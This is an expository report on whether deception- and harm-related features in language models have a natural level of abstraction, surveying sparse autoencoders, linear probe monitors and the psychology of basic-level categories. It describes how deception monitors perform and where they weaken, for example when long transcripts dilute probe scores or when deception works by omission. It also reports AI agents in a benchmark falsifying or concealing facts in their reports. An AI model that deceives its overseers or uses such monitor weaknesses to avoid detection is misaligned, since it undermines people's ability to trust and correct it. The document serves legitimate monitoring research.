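# At What Level of Abstraction Should We Expect Safety-Relevant Features in Language Models?

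## Features, monitors and four meanings of a natural level

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal state. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, and some of it aims to find what in that internal state accompanies deception or harmful requests, so that an automatic monitor can watch for it while people use the model. Anyone who builds such a monitor has to choose how broad a category to detect. A white lie is a kind of lie, a lie is a kind of deception, and deception is a kind of misconduct, and the model may represent some of these more cleanly than others. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people favour the middle of such taxonomies. Someone who sees a kitchen chair, for example, will usually call it a chair rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. If language models acquire the same structure from human text,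 deception and harm might also have a natural level at which a monitor could look for them.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand, called the activation. Geometrically, the activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

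A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the speaker lying. Most work in the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so some of the features' directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a small example to show how features can still be recovered. Three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative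 readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the features' actual strengths. But if all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is zero, as it would be if none were present. So three features can share two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together.

### Sparse autoencoders

The directions in a real model are unknown. A sparse autoencoder, also called a dictionary, is a small second network that estimates them from a large store of activations, without any labels. The version below follows Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied it to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation. The encoder computes a strength $z_i$ for each of $F$ units:

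$$z_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by giving each unit a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adding the directions up:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts $\mathbf{e}_i$, $b_i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

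$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\Big]$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes every active unit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

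The units are called latents. Their number, $F$, is the width, which the researcher picks before training. Sparsity, meaning how few latents are active at once, depends on $\lambda$ or, in some designs, on a fixed cap. Width is like the size of a vocabulary, and sparsity is like a limit on how many words each description can use. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons in the relevant layer. Eight months later, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

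Both settings affect the level of the learned latents. In the 1-million dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. In the 34-million dictionary, they found one whose strongest responses are nearly all to the Golden Gate Bridge. These examples show that latents can differ greatly in breadth, but not that the smaller dictionary lacks a bridge latent. To see the effect of sparsity, suppose two properties have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Representing them with two separate latents adds $2\lambda$ to the loss through the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation and adds only $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, about 1.41λ. A dedicated latent for a combination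 that occurs often therefore lowers the loss, if the dictionary has room for it. Two known effects complicate the picture: feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a wider dictionary replace a broad one, and feature absorption, where a broad latent does not activate on cases that a narrower latent has taken over.

This is why "latent" and "feature" need separate meanings. Templeton and colleagues called their units features, and many readers still do. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. Researchers choose the number of latents, and doubling a dictionary's width doesn't change the model or how many features it has, which is unknown. The match between latents and features is also incomplete. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, roughly 65% of the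 latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, and the three dictionaries are only known to account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks consist of features in any fundamental sense or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent that fires on both a con man in a novel and a model's own false report represents something, but possibly not what a safety monitor needs to detect.

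### Probes, alarms and how to score them

A probe starts from the other end. The researcher names a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a simple classifier to the activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the standard linear form. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$, the score is

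$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j + b\Big)$$

where training fits the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe becomes a monitor once somebody picks a threshold $\tau$ and the system raises an alarm whenever $s > \tau$. Since the language model computes its activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny, and Google DeepMind now runs probes of this family in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

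The labels used to train a probe fix its level of generality in advance, whereas a dictionary's level emerges from training. A probe can also succeed on a property that plays no part in what the trained model computes because, as Shi and colleagues point out, even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their input linearly readable.

A detector can be judged by its AUROC or by the share of deceptive replies it catches at a given false alarm rate, and it can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a probe scores four deceptive replies at 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and five honest ones at 0.85, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. There are twenty ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one, and the deceptive reply has the higher score in sixteen of them. The AUROC is the share of such pairs, here 0.8; guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AUROC doesn't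 depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one to decide when to raise an alarm. With the threshold $\tau$ at 0.6, the monitor catches three of the four deceptive replies and flags one of the five honest ones, a false alarm rate of 20%. To avoid that false alarm, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.85, and the monitor then catches only one of the four deceptive replies.

Real monitors need false alarm rates far below 20%. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every deceptive reply, even if the monitor catches every deceptive reply. At such low rates, a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few deceptive replies. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority. They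 trained a probe to detect falsification, meaning an explicit false claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts. On 332 runs, 37 of which contained falsification, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the runs with falsification at a false alarm rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance. The false-alarm rate is per turn, but catches are counted per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The probe also used activations from a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, rather than from the Gemini agent that wrote them.

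### Generality, depth and length

"Level of abstraction" has at least three senses in this literature, and only generality in a taxonomy, such as the range from white lie to misconduct, is at issue here. Layer depth is a different sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes English latents for punctuation, function words and word parts in layers 0 and 2, for whole phrases and clauses in layers 4 and 8, and for lists, registers of style and the flow of a dialogue by layer 15. But features at the same depth can differ in generality. Templeton and colleagues took all their activations from the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and found both the tourist-attraction latent and the more specific Golden Gate Bridge latent there.

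Length of text is a third matter. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, perhaps partly because, under the formula above, ten suspicious tokens among ten thousand harmless ones barely move the average. They replaced the overall average with the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring short window. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a post on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, a dictionary method whose unit is a whole turn of conversation. The breadth of a concept doesn't depend on the length of text, since a white lie can take three words or an hour of conversation. But length and generality can be hard to separate in practice, because some forms of deception only show up across a long record. For example, an agent can leave out a failure it saw twelve turns earlier without writing a false sentence in its report.

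### Four things a natural level can be

Even with generality singled out, "the natural level" still has more than one meaning, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

In psychology, the natural level is the one people name first, which this report calls the naming level. Experimenters can measure it by showing people objects and recording the words they use, or by timing how fast people confirm that an object belongs to a category. The naming level is well known for a chair but less obvious for a misleading quarterly report, though "they lied" seems a reasonable guess at what people would say first.

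A separation level is a property of the model. It is the level at which activations best separate the cases that fall under a concept from those that do not. One could look for it by training separate probes for white lies, lies, deception and so on, with equal amounts of data, and comparing their AUROC on fresh cases. A fair comparison is difficult because the score depends on the contrast cases. White lies, for example, are much easier to distinguish from sincere weather reports than from other lies. The score also depends on whether the probe is linear. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two rare features share one dimension, a linear readout can never explain more than half of the variance of either, while a readout that sets negative values to zero explains nearly all of it. A concept may therefore seem poorly separated at some level only because the probe was linear.

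Another meaning is the dictionary level, the level at which a sparse autoencoder of a given width has a latent. The width has to be specified, as the examples of the bridge and the tourist attractions suggest. If someone reports from one dictionary that a model "has a deception feature", that finding depends on both the model and a setting used to train the dictionary.

An operator cares most about the monitoring level, the level at which a detector catches the most cases for a fixed false alarm rate. This level depends on the traffic as well as the model. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with an attack look much like requests from people defending their own systems, so too broad a target would give the operator too many false alarms. Agent runs by Zhang and colleagues give a small example involving deception. Besides the falsification probe, they tested a broader detector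 that fires when any one of three probes does: falsification, concealment (leaving out a known and important fact) or equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). At a 2% false alarm rate on the same 332 runs, the broader detector caught 35.9% of its 39 cases, while the falsification probe caught 56.8% of its 37. The broader detector did worse here, but with only two additional positives, the test can hardly show how much breadth might help in catching concealment.

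The four levels need not coincide. For example, people might say "lie" while the activations best separate a narrower kind of falsehood, and a dictionary of a given width might have no latent for either.

### The argument for a natural level

The case for expecting them to coincide has four premises.

1. Attributes in the world come in bundles, and the bundles favour a middle level of a taxonomy.
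2. Models trained on human text learn the same structure.
3. Dictionary learning recovers that structure from the activations.
4. Deception and harm have structure of this kind.

If all four hold, deception and harm have a natural level, and a sparse autoencoder should have latents there for a monitor to watch.

The first premise rests on the idea that the middle of a taxonomy gives the most information for the least detail. Someone who learns that an object is a chair also learns that it probably has a seat, a back and legs, and what people do with it. Learning only that it is furniture gives almost none of this information, and learning that it is a kitchen chair adds little. The second premise extends this idea to models through the text they learn from. A model might learn the bundles of attributes themselves from what people write about chairs, or it might learn the middle level simply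 because writers use the word "chair" so often. The weaker version of this premise is that models draw category boundaries where people do, and the stronger version is that they also share people's sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tested both versions with classic data from psychology, and Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with sets of active latents.

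The third premise depends on what "recovers" means. If middle-level latents appear over a broad range of widths, a researcher can find the natural level by looking. If they appear only at one particular width, the researcher would have to know the level already to choose the right dictionary. The fourth premise concerns the subject matter rather than the machinery. Chairs share visible parts, but lies largely share a relation between what a speaker says, what the speaker believes and what the listener is meant to believe. A false sentence can therefore look exactly like an honest mistake. Harmful requests may have even less in common on the surface. Instructions for a poison and a plan to harass a colleague share a kind of outcome and perhaps little else.

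The first premise concerns the naming level, the second the separation level, the third the dictionary level, and the fourth extends these claims to deception and harm. To show that a monitor would be useful, the argument must also assume that the level with the cleanest latent is the level where a monitor catches the most cases at a false alarm rate an operator can tolerate. Even if the argument fails, its practical conclusion could still hold, because a team with good labels can train a probe at a middle level whether or not any dictionary has a latent there.

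## The basic level: why people prefer the middle of a taxonomy

The premise that attributes come in bundles that favour a middle level rests mainly on twelve experiments from the 1970s. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that the world already has structure, whereas many anthropologists and psychologists of the time thought each culture imposed its own categories on a continuous world. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, and things that look like chairs are more likely to be good for sitting on than things that look like cats. Rosch and her colleagues expected people's preferred categories to follow these bundles. They called the preferred level (chair) the basic level, the broader level above it (furniture) superordinate, and the narrower level below it (kitchen chair) subordinate.

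### Experiments on ordinary objects

The experiments used nine taxonomies of common things. Each had one superordinate name, three names that Rosch and colleagues expected to be basic, and two subordinate names for each of those three. In the first experiment, 200 students each wrote down every attribute they could think of for nine of the 90 names. The researchers kept an attribute if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name had listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. No attributes remained for furniture. The list for chair included legs, a seat, a back and holding people. The list for kitchen chair added nothing to this, and the list for living room chair added only that the chair is large and soft and has a cushion.

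In the second experiment, another 200 students described, in order, the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted if at least four of the 20 students put it at the same point in the same sequence. People sit down on a kitchen chair much as they do on any other chair, but almost no movements apply to furniture in general. The table gives the average number of shared attributes and movements in the six taxonomies where the researchers had placed the basic level correctly.

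| Taxonomy | Attributes: superordinate | Attributes: basic | Attributes: subordinate | Movements: superordinate | Movements: basic | Movements: subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
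| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Moving from the superordinate to the basic level adds many attributes in every case, while the next level down usually adds few. Vehicles are a partial exception, since narrow names such as sports car added five more attributes.

The basic level for trees, fish and birds was higher than the researchers expected. They had predicted maple, trout and sparrow, based on anthropologists' work on folk names for plants. The students listed 14 attributes for bird and only about two more for particular kinds of bird, so for them the basic level was bird.

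Lists of attributes and movements both depend on words, so the third experiment compared shapes. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of 64 objects from photographs, scaled them to the same size, overlaid them in pairs and measured the ratio of shared to unshared area. In 15 of 16 cases, objects overlapped more with others in the same basic category than with other members of the same superordinate. Objects in the same subordinate category overlapped more still, but the increase was much smaller. In a companion experiment, students looked at outlines that averaged two objects. When both objects belonged to the same basic category, students named that category correctly 78% of the time. When the objects came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, students identified the superordinate no better than chance unless one of the original objects was still recognisable.

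People recognised objects faster at the basic level than at the levels above and below it. Forty-five students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds on average with basic names, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names. Subordinate judgments were the slowest even though the wrong names always came from a different superordinate category (a student might hear "delicious apple" before seeing a chair), which should have made them easy.

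When students named pictures freely, they almost always used the basic name. Some students received packets in which only a subordinate name would have distinguished a picture from the others, yet 530 of their 540 answers were basic names. Word frequency alone does not explain this preference. In nine of the 15 comparisons the researchers could make, the superordinate word was more frequent in written English than the basic word, yet students hardly ever used it. A language model therefore could not reproduce the preference just by favouring the more frequent of two words.

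The remaining experiments extended the result to children and to another language. Three-year-olds matched two pictures from the same basic category 99% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the pictures shared only a superordinate category. In interviews, fluent users of American Sign Language had consistent signs for 90% of the basic categories of man-made things and fruit, 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. Memory for text shows a similar bias toward the basic level. In *The Basic-Level Convergence Effect in Memory Distortions*, Pansky and Koriat (2004) gave people stories with either narrow terms such as "sports car" or broad ones such as "vehicle". In both cases, people tended to misremember the term as the basic one, "car".

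### Rosch's explanation, and why cue validity falls short

Rosch and colleagues used the term "cognitive economy" for getting the most information with the least detail. People can predict more about an object from a narrow category, but they waste effort on distinctions that don't matter to what they are doing. The best compromise is the broadest category whose members still share many attributes.

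To make the idea precise, they used cue validity, the probability $P(c\mid f)$ that an object belongs to category $c$ given that it has attribute $f$. Wings are a good cue to birds because most winged things are birds. But cue validity can never fall as a category grows, so it can't favor the middle of a taxonomy over the levels above it. Suppose that a picture book shows 100 winged things, of which 95 are animals, 60 are birds and 5 are robins. The validity of wings is then 0.05 for robin, 0.60 for bird and 0.95 for animal. This order can never reverse, because every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal. The psychologist Gregory Murphy raised this objection in 1982, as Corter and Gluck (1992) recount in *Explaining Basic Categories*.

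Rosch and colleagues had seen the difficulty. They defined the cue validity of a whole category as the sum of the cue validities of its attributes, and said in a footnote that this sum is not a probability. Furniture then scores low because it has hardly any common attributes to add up. A middle level can now score highest, but that result depends mostly on which attributes are counted as belonging to the category, and little on cue validity itself.

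The reverse probability, $P(f\mid c)$, is the chance that a member of the category has the attribute. It is generally highest for the narrowest categories, since robins vary less than birds do. Multiplying $P(f\mid c)$ by $P(c\mid f)$ doesn't reliably pick out the basic level either. When Corter and Gluck tried this on attribute lists from three of Rosch's taxonomies, the product was highest at the superordinate level in seven of nine cases.

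### Category utility

Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a different measure, category utility, which is the improvement in someone's guesses about an object's attributes when they learn its category. The measure assumes that people guess in proportion to what they have seen, as they tend to do in experiments on learning probabilities. If a quarter of all objects have some attribute, a person guesses "present" a quarter of the time and is right with probability $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. Squared probabilities therefore appear throughout the formula:

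$$\mathrm{CU}(c) = P(c)\sum_{k}\sum_{v}\Big[P(f_k = v\mid c)^2 - P(f_k = v)^2\Big]$$

The index $k$ runs over the attributes and $v$ over the values each can take, such as present and absent. The bracket gives the improvement in guessing an attribute's value that comes from knowing the category, and $P(c)$ weights that improvement by how often the category comes up. To compare levels, Corter and Gluck average this quantity over all the categories at each level.

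An invented example shows how the middle level of a taxonomy can be preferable to the levels above and below it. Eight equally common kinds of item form two superordinate groups of four kinds, four basic groups of two, and eight subordinate groups of one. One attribute separates the two superordinate groups, just as having an engine might separate vehicles from furniture. Each basic group has three attributes that occur nowhere else, and each subordinate group has one. That makes 1 + 12 + 8 = 21 binary attributes.

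With no information about an item, a person expects to guess 0.5 + 12 × 0.625 + 8 × 0.781 = 14.25 attributes correctly. If they learn that it is furniture, the dividing attribute becomes certain and contributes 1. Of the twelve basic-group attributes, six belong to vehicles and are certainly absent, and each of the other six is present in half of furniture, which gives 6 + 6 × 0.5 = 9. Of the eight subordinate attributes, four are certainly absent and each of the other four is present in a quarter of furniture, which gives 4 + 4 × 0.625 = 6.5. The expected score is therefore 1 + 9 + 6.5 = 16.5, a gain of 2.25. The same steps give the other rows.

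| What the person learns | Number of categories | Expected correct guesses | Gain | Gain per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate group | 2 | 16.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| Basic group | 4 | 20 | 5.75 | 1.438 |
| Subordinate group | 8 | 21 | 6.75 | 0.844 |

In this example, the basic level has the highest utility per category, but the subordinate level has the highest total gain. More detail can't lower the expected score, so without a penalty for extra categories, the narrowest level always does at least as well as any other. Averaging across categories adds such a penalty, because each narrow category comes up rarely and so contributes little.

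Another option is to subtract a fixed penalty from the gain for each category. In this world, the basic level scores highest if the penalty is between 0.25 and 1.75 correct guesses per category. Below that range the subordinate level scores highest, and just above it the superordinate level does. The basic level is therefore best over a fairly wide range of penalties, but the attributes themselves don't determine which penalty to use.

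The result also depends on which attributes we count. If we describe the same objects with three more attributes that divide furniture from vehicles, the superordinate level scores 1.875 and the basic level 1.813.

Corter and Gluck found the same sensitivity with real lists. Using attributes that people had given for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, they found that utility was highest at the basic level in all nine cases. But that test included nothing outside each superordinate, so learning that something was fruit added no information and the superordinate scored zero by construction. When they added an invented contrasting category with entirely different attributes, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases, and in none of the fruit cases. The invented category probably made fruit too distinctive, since other real foods share attributes such as sweetness with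 it. When they let the invented category share two attributes with fruit, the basic level again scored highest for apple and peach, but not for grapes.

Artificial categories offer a cleaner test because the experimenter controls the attributes and nobody has met the names before. In one experiment, students learned made-up names for drawings of fictitious tools at three levels. They verified the middle names fastest, in 678 milliseconds, against 723 for the narrow names and 879 for the broad ones. Category utility was also highest for the middle level, at 0.47, against 0.30 for the narrow level and 0.31 for the broad one. The near tie between those two doesn't predict that the broad names would be so much slower. German researchers moved the attributes between levels. With one set of drawings, the broadest level became basic, and with another the narrowest did. Category utility was highest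 at the correct level in both of their clear cases and tied for first in the remaining one. Attribute structure is therefore enough to produce a basic level, which need not be the middle one.

### Experts and penguins

If the basic level depends on which attributes people count, it should differ for people who know more of them. Rosch and colleagues found a hint of this by chance. Most of their students could say little about kinds of airplane, but one, a former airplane mechanic, listed many additional attributes, described different movements for different engines, and pictured planes from underneath.

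*Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested the effect directly with dog experts and birdwatchers who had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices in the other's subject. When asked to list attributes in the subject they knew less well, people gave far fewer new ones for a particular breed or species than for "dog" or "bird". In their own subject, they gave almost as many for the breed or species. About three-quarters of the attributes experts gave for a breed or species applied to none of the others on the list, so they knew attributes that distinguish, for example, robins from crows.

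Naming changed too, but more for birdwatchers than for dog experts. Birdwatchers used the narrow name, such as "robin" instead of "bird", for 74% of bird pictures, while dog experts used the breed name for only 40% of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that this is because birdwatching is mostly telling species apart at a glance, whereas a dog expert may spend decades breeding or training one or two breeds. On this account, experts can use a narrow name once they know it, but it becomes their first choice through regular use.

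Expertise changed recognition times less. Birdwatchers took 635 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a robin or some other named species, and 616 to confirm that it showed a bird. For dogs, where they were novices, the times were 731 for the breed and 638 for "dog". Expertise nearly closed the gap between the two levels but did not make recognition clearly faster at the narrow one. The pattern is similar in the invented world. Giving each subordinate group three attributes of its own instead of one, to match the basic groups, raises the subordinate level's utility from 59% to 71% of the basic level's. Each subordinate group would need more than 20 such attributes for its level to overtake the basic level.

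Tanaka and Taylor therefore conclude that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach, without claiming that the basic level moves. Dog is still the broadest category whose members have much the same shape, for experts as well as novices. Whether the basic level moved is partly a matter of definition. It did move for the birdwatchers if we define it by the name people prefer, but not if we define it as the broadest level with a common shape.

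Even people without expertise depart from the basic level for unusual members of a category. They are quicker to confirm that a picture shows a penguin than that it shows a bird, and quicker to confirm that it shows a racing car than that it shows a car. Tanaka and Taylor take these results from experiments by Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and by Murphy and Brownell (1985). Murphy and Brownell's explanation is that people reach a category easily when it is both informative and distinct from its neighbours. The category "penguin" meets both conditions, whereas "robin" is informative but not very distinct, because robins look much like other small birds. The preferred level in a single taxonomy can therefore vary between members, depending on how typical they are.

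This makes it harder to identify a natural level of abstraction for deception. An auditor may have a ready name for a particular kind of accounting trick that other people would call lying, and an unusual case, such as a technically true statement meant to mislead, may need its own name.

### Emotions and events

Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects. In another footnote, they noted that for abstract categories such as causality or democracy, shape and movement don't vary together with the other attributes. They thought their general principle, that categories form so that they differ as much as possible, might still apply beyond concrete objects. For deception and harm, we therefore can't use the experiments on outlines, only those on attribute lists, naming and speed of recognition.

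Tanaka and Taylor note that a basic level defined by people's preferences can also apply to emotions and personality traits, citing Shaver and colleagues (1987) on emotions. Anger, for example, could be a basic category between unpleasant feelings and a narrower state such as irritation. This extension concerns how people divide up and name their experience, and it lacks an independent physical measurement like shape overlap for chairs.

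Events are a closer comparison, since telling a lie is something a person does at a particular time. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, had people generate nine taxonomies of events and then list attributes at three levels. They listed significantly more attributes for the middle categories than for the broad ones, but not significantly more for the narrow categories than for the middle ones. Rosch and colleagues had found the same pattern for furniture and tools.

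Where the middle lies may depend on the language. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* finds that Maniq, a language spoken by hunter-gatherers in southern Thailand, has highly specific basic verbs for eating and drinking. The distinctions reflect things that matter in Maniq culture, but the paper concludes that cultural importance can't be the whole explanation, because everyone eats and drinks.

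Psychologists later applied more of Rosch's object tests to routine social events. People again listed many more actions for the middle level than for the broadest, but no more for the narrowest level than for the middle. They recognised an action as part of an event fastest when the event had a middle-level name, and they mostly chose middle-level names for short stories. But when people rated the similarity of pairs of stories, the gap between similarity within a category and similarity across categories was widest at the broadest level, the reverse of the usual result for objects. The researchers concluded that events have a basic level, but that it is less sharp and less stable than the one for objects.

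People named these events at a different level from the one at which the categories differed most. If lies behave like other events, people might think of the word "lie" first, even though the largest difference is between deception in general and honest dealing.

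## Prototypes and graded membership, in people and in models

Knowing how broad a category is doesn't tell us whether all its members are equally good examples of it. Robins and penguins are both birds, yet people find the robin a much better example. If lies differ in the same way, a monitor for lying may score one reply at 0.9 and another at 0.5 because the second, though just as much a lie, is an unusual one. The lower score could also mean that the second reply is a borderline case, or that it is an ordinary lie that leaves less evidence in the activations.

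### Good and bad examples

In 1973, Rosch began asking people to rate how well the members of a category fit their idea of it. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) explained the task to students by calling a retriever a "very doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one, regardless of which a person would rather own. The students then rated pictures of cars, chairs and other objects from 1, a very good example, to 7, a very poor one. Such typicality ratings predict how people perform on other tasks. Hampton (2007) recounts in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that people process typical members faster, learn them more quickly and remember them better.

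To explain why some members of a category are better examples than others, Rosch and Mervis drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had argued in 1953 that the things a word refers to need not have anything in common, and may be linked by overlapping similarities, as the members of a family are. Suppose a category has four members with the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE. No attribute belongs to all four members, but B, C and D each belong to two, and A and E each belong to one. If each attribute is worth one point for every member that has it, and a member's score is the sum of its attributes' points, BC and CD score 4, and AB and DE score 3. Rosch and Mervis hypothesized that people see the members with the highest scores as the most typical.

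Rosch and Mervis tested it on six broad categories with 20 members each. Four hundred students listed attributes of the items, with 90 seconds for each item. The researchers scored the items as above and compared the scores with typicality ratings from other people.

| Category | Correlation between score and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical members | Attributes shared by the five least typical members |
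|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. People still insisted that the members must share many attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and those examples do have a lot in common. Typical examples could also mislead someone who builds a probe. The textbook lies in a training set may share many attributes that unusual lies lack, and the probe could learn those attributes instead of anything common to all lies.

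Typical members also belong less strongly to other categories. The link between shared attributes and typicality holds at the basic level too, where correlations for pictures of individual objects ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. With real categories, it is hard to tell which came first, the attributes or the sense of what is typical, so Rosch and Mervis also taught people invented categories of letter strings in which they controlled the overlap. People learned a string more easily, and rated it as more typical, when it shared more letters with the rest of its category.

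A prototype is a summary of a category, such as a list of its most common attributes. On the rival exemplar account, people store individual cases and compare new items with those. The two accounts can lead to different predictions when a category has separate clusters. If its known members have sizes 1, 2, 8 and 9, an item of size 5 matches the average exactly but is far from every stored case. Deception could well have such clusters, with bluffing at cards in one and false accounting in another. A detector based on the average deceptive activation would then target a point between the clusters, while one that compares each reply with known cases might avoid this error.

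For some categories, the best example is an extreme case. Hampton illustrates this with bullies, since a more aggressive person is a better example of a bully. This may matter for harm, because people often form categories around a goal or a danger.

### Penguins, bookends and odd numbers

Typicality is easy to confuse with degree of membership. Rosch and Mervis's rating scale adds to the confusion because they told students to use 7 both for a very poor example and for something that "is not a member at all". A penguin is a poor example of a bird but still fully a bird, so its low typicality is not evidence of partial membership.

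Degree of membership is how far an item belongs to a category, from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members. A category has a vague boundary if it has no definite cutoff. For example, no exact height separates tall men from the rest. Both differ from uncertainty about the facts. A better look at a small shape flying at dusk would settle whether it is a bird or a bat, but a closer look at a pair of bookends won't settle whether they are furniture.

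A category can have a vague boundary without having degrees of membership. If men under 170 cm are clearly not tall and men over 180 cm clearly are, one could say that "he is tall" is neither true nor false of a man of 172 cm. Hampton describes a method, proposed by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, for deriving degrees from such a boundary. A man's degree of tallness is the share of reasonable cutoffs that would count him as tall. If the cutoffs are spread evenly from 170 to 180 cm, the man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2. Hampton objects that the method needs a measurable scale, such as height. There is no such scale for being a fruit, so he thinks the order in which avocados and pumpkins qualify comes from their similarity to the prototype.

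The standard evidence on category boundaries comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*. Thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then judged the same items again a few weeks later. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers the second time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

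Hampton warns against treating the share of people who say yes as the degree of membership, for example by concluding that chess is a sport to degree 0.6 because 60% of people say it is. The same 60% can arise in different ways. Six people in ten may firmly believe that chess is a sport while the other four firmly believe that it isn't, or everyone may be unsure and say yes with probability 0.6. In both cases, two people picked at random disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). But on a second test, nobody changes their answer in the first case, while 48% do in the second. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed some of their answers, but less often than they disagreed with each other, so the split reflects both stable differences between people and hesitation within them.

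The same data show how typicality and membership might be related. Hampton's threshold model assumes that people judge how similar an item is to the category and say yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which varies between people and occasions. Write $s$ for the similarity, $\theta$ for the average threshold and $\sigma$ for its spread. The probability of a yes is then

$$M(s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

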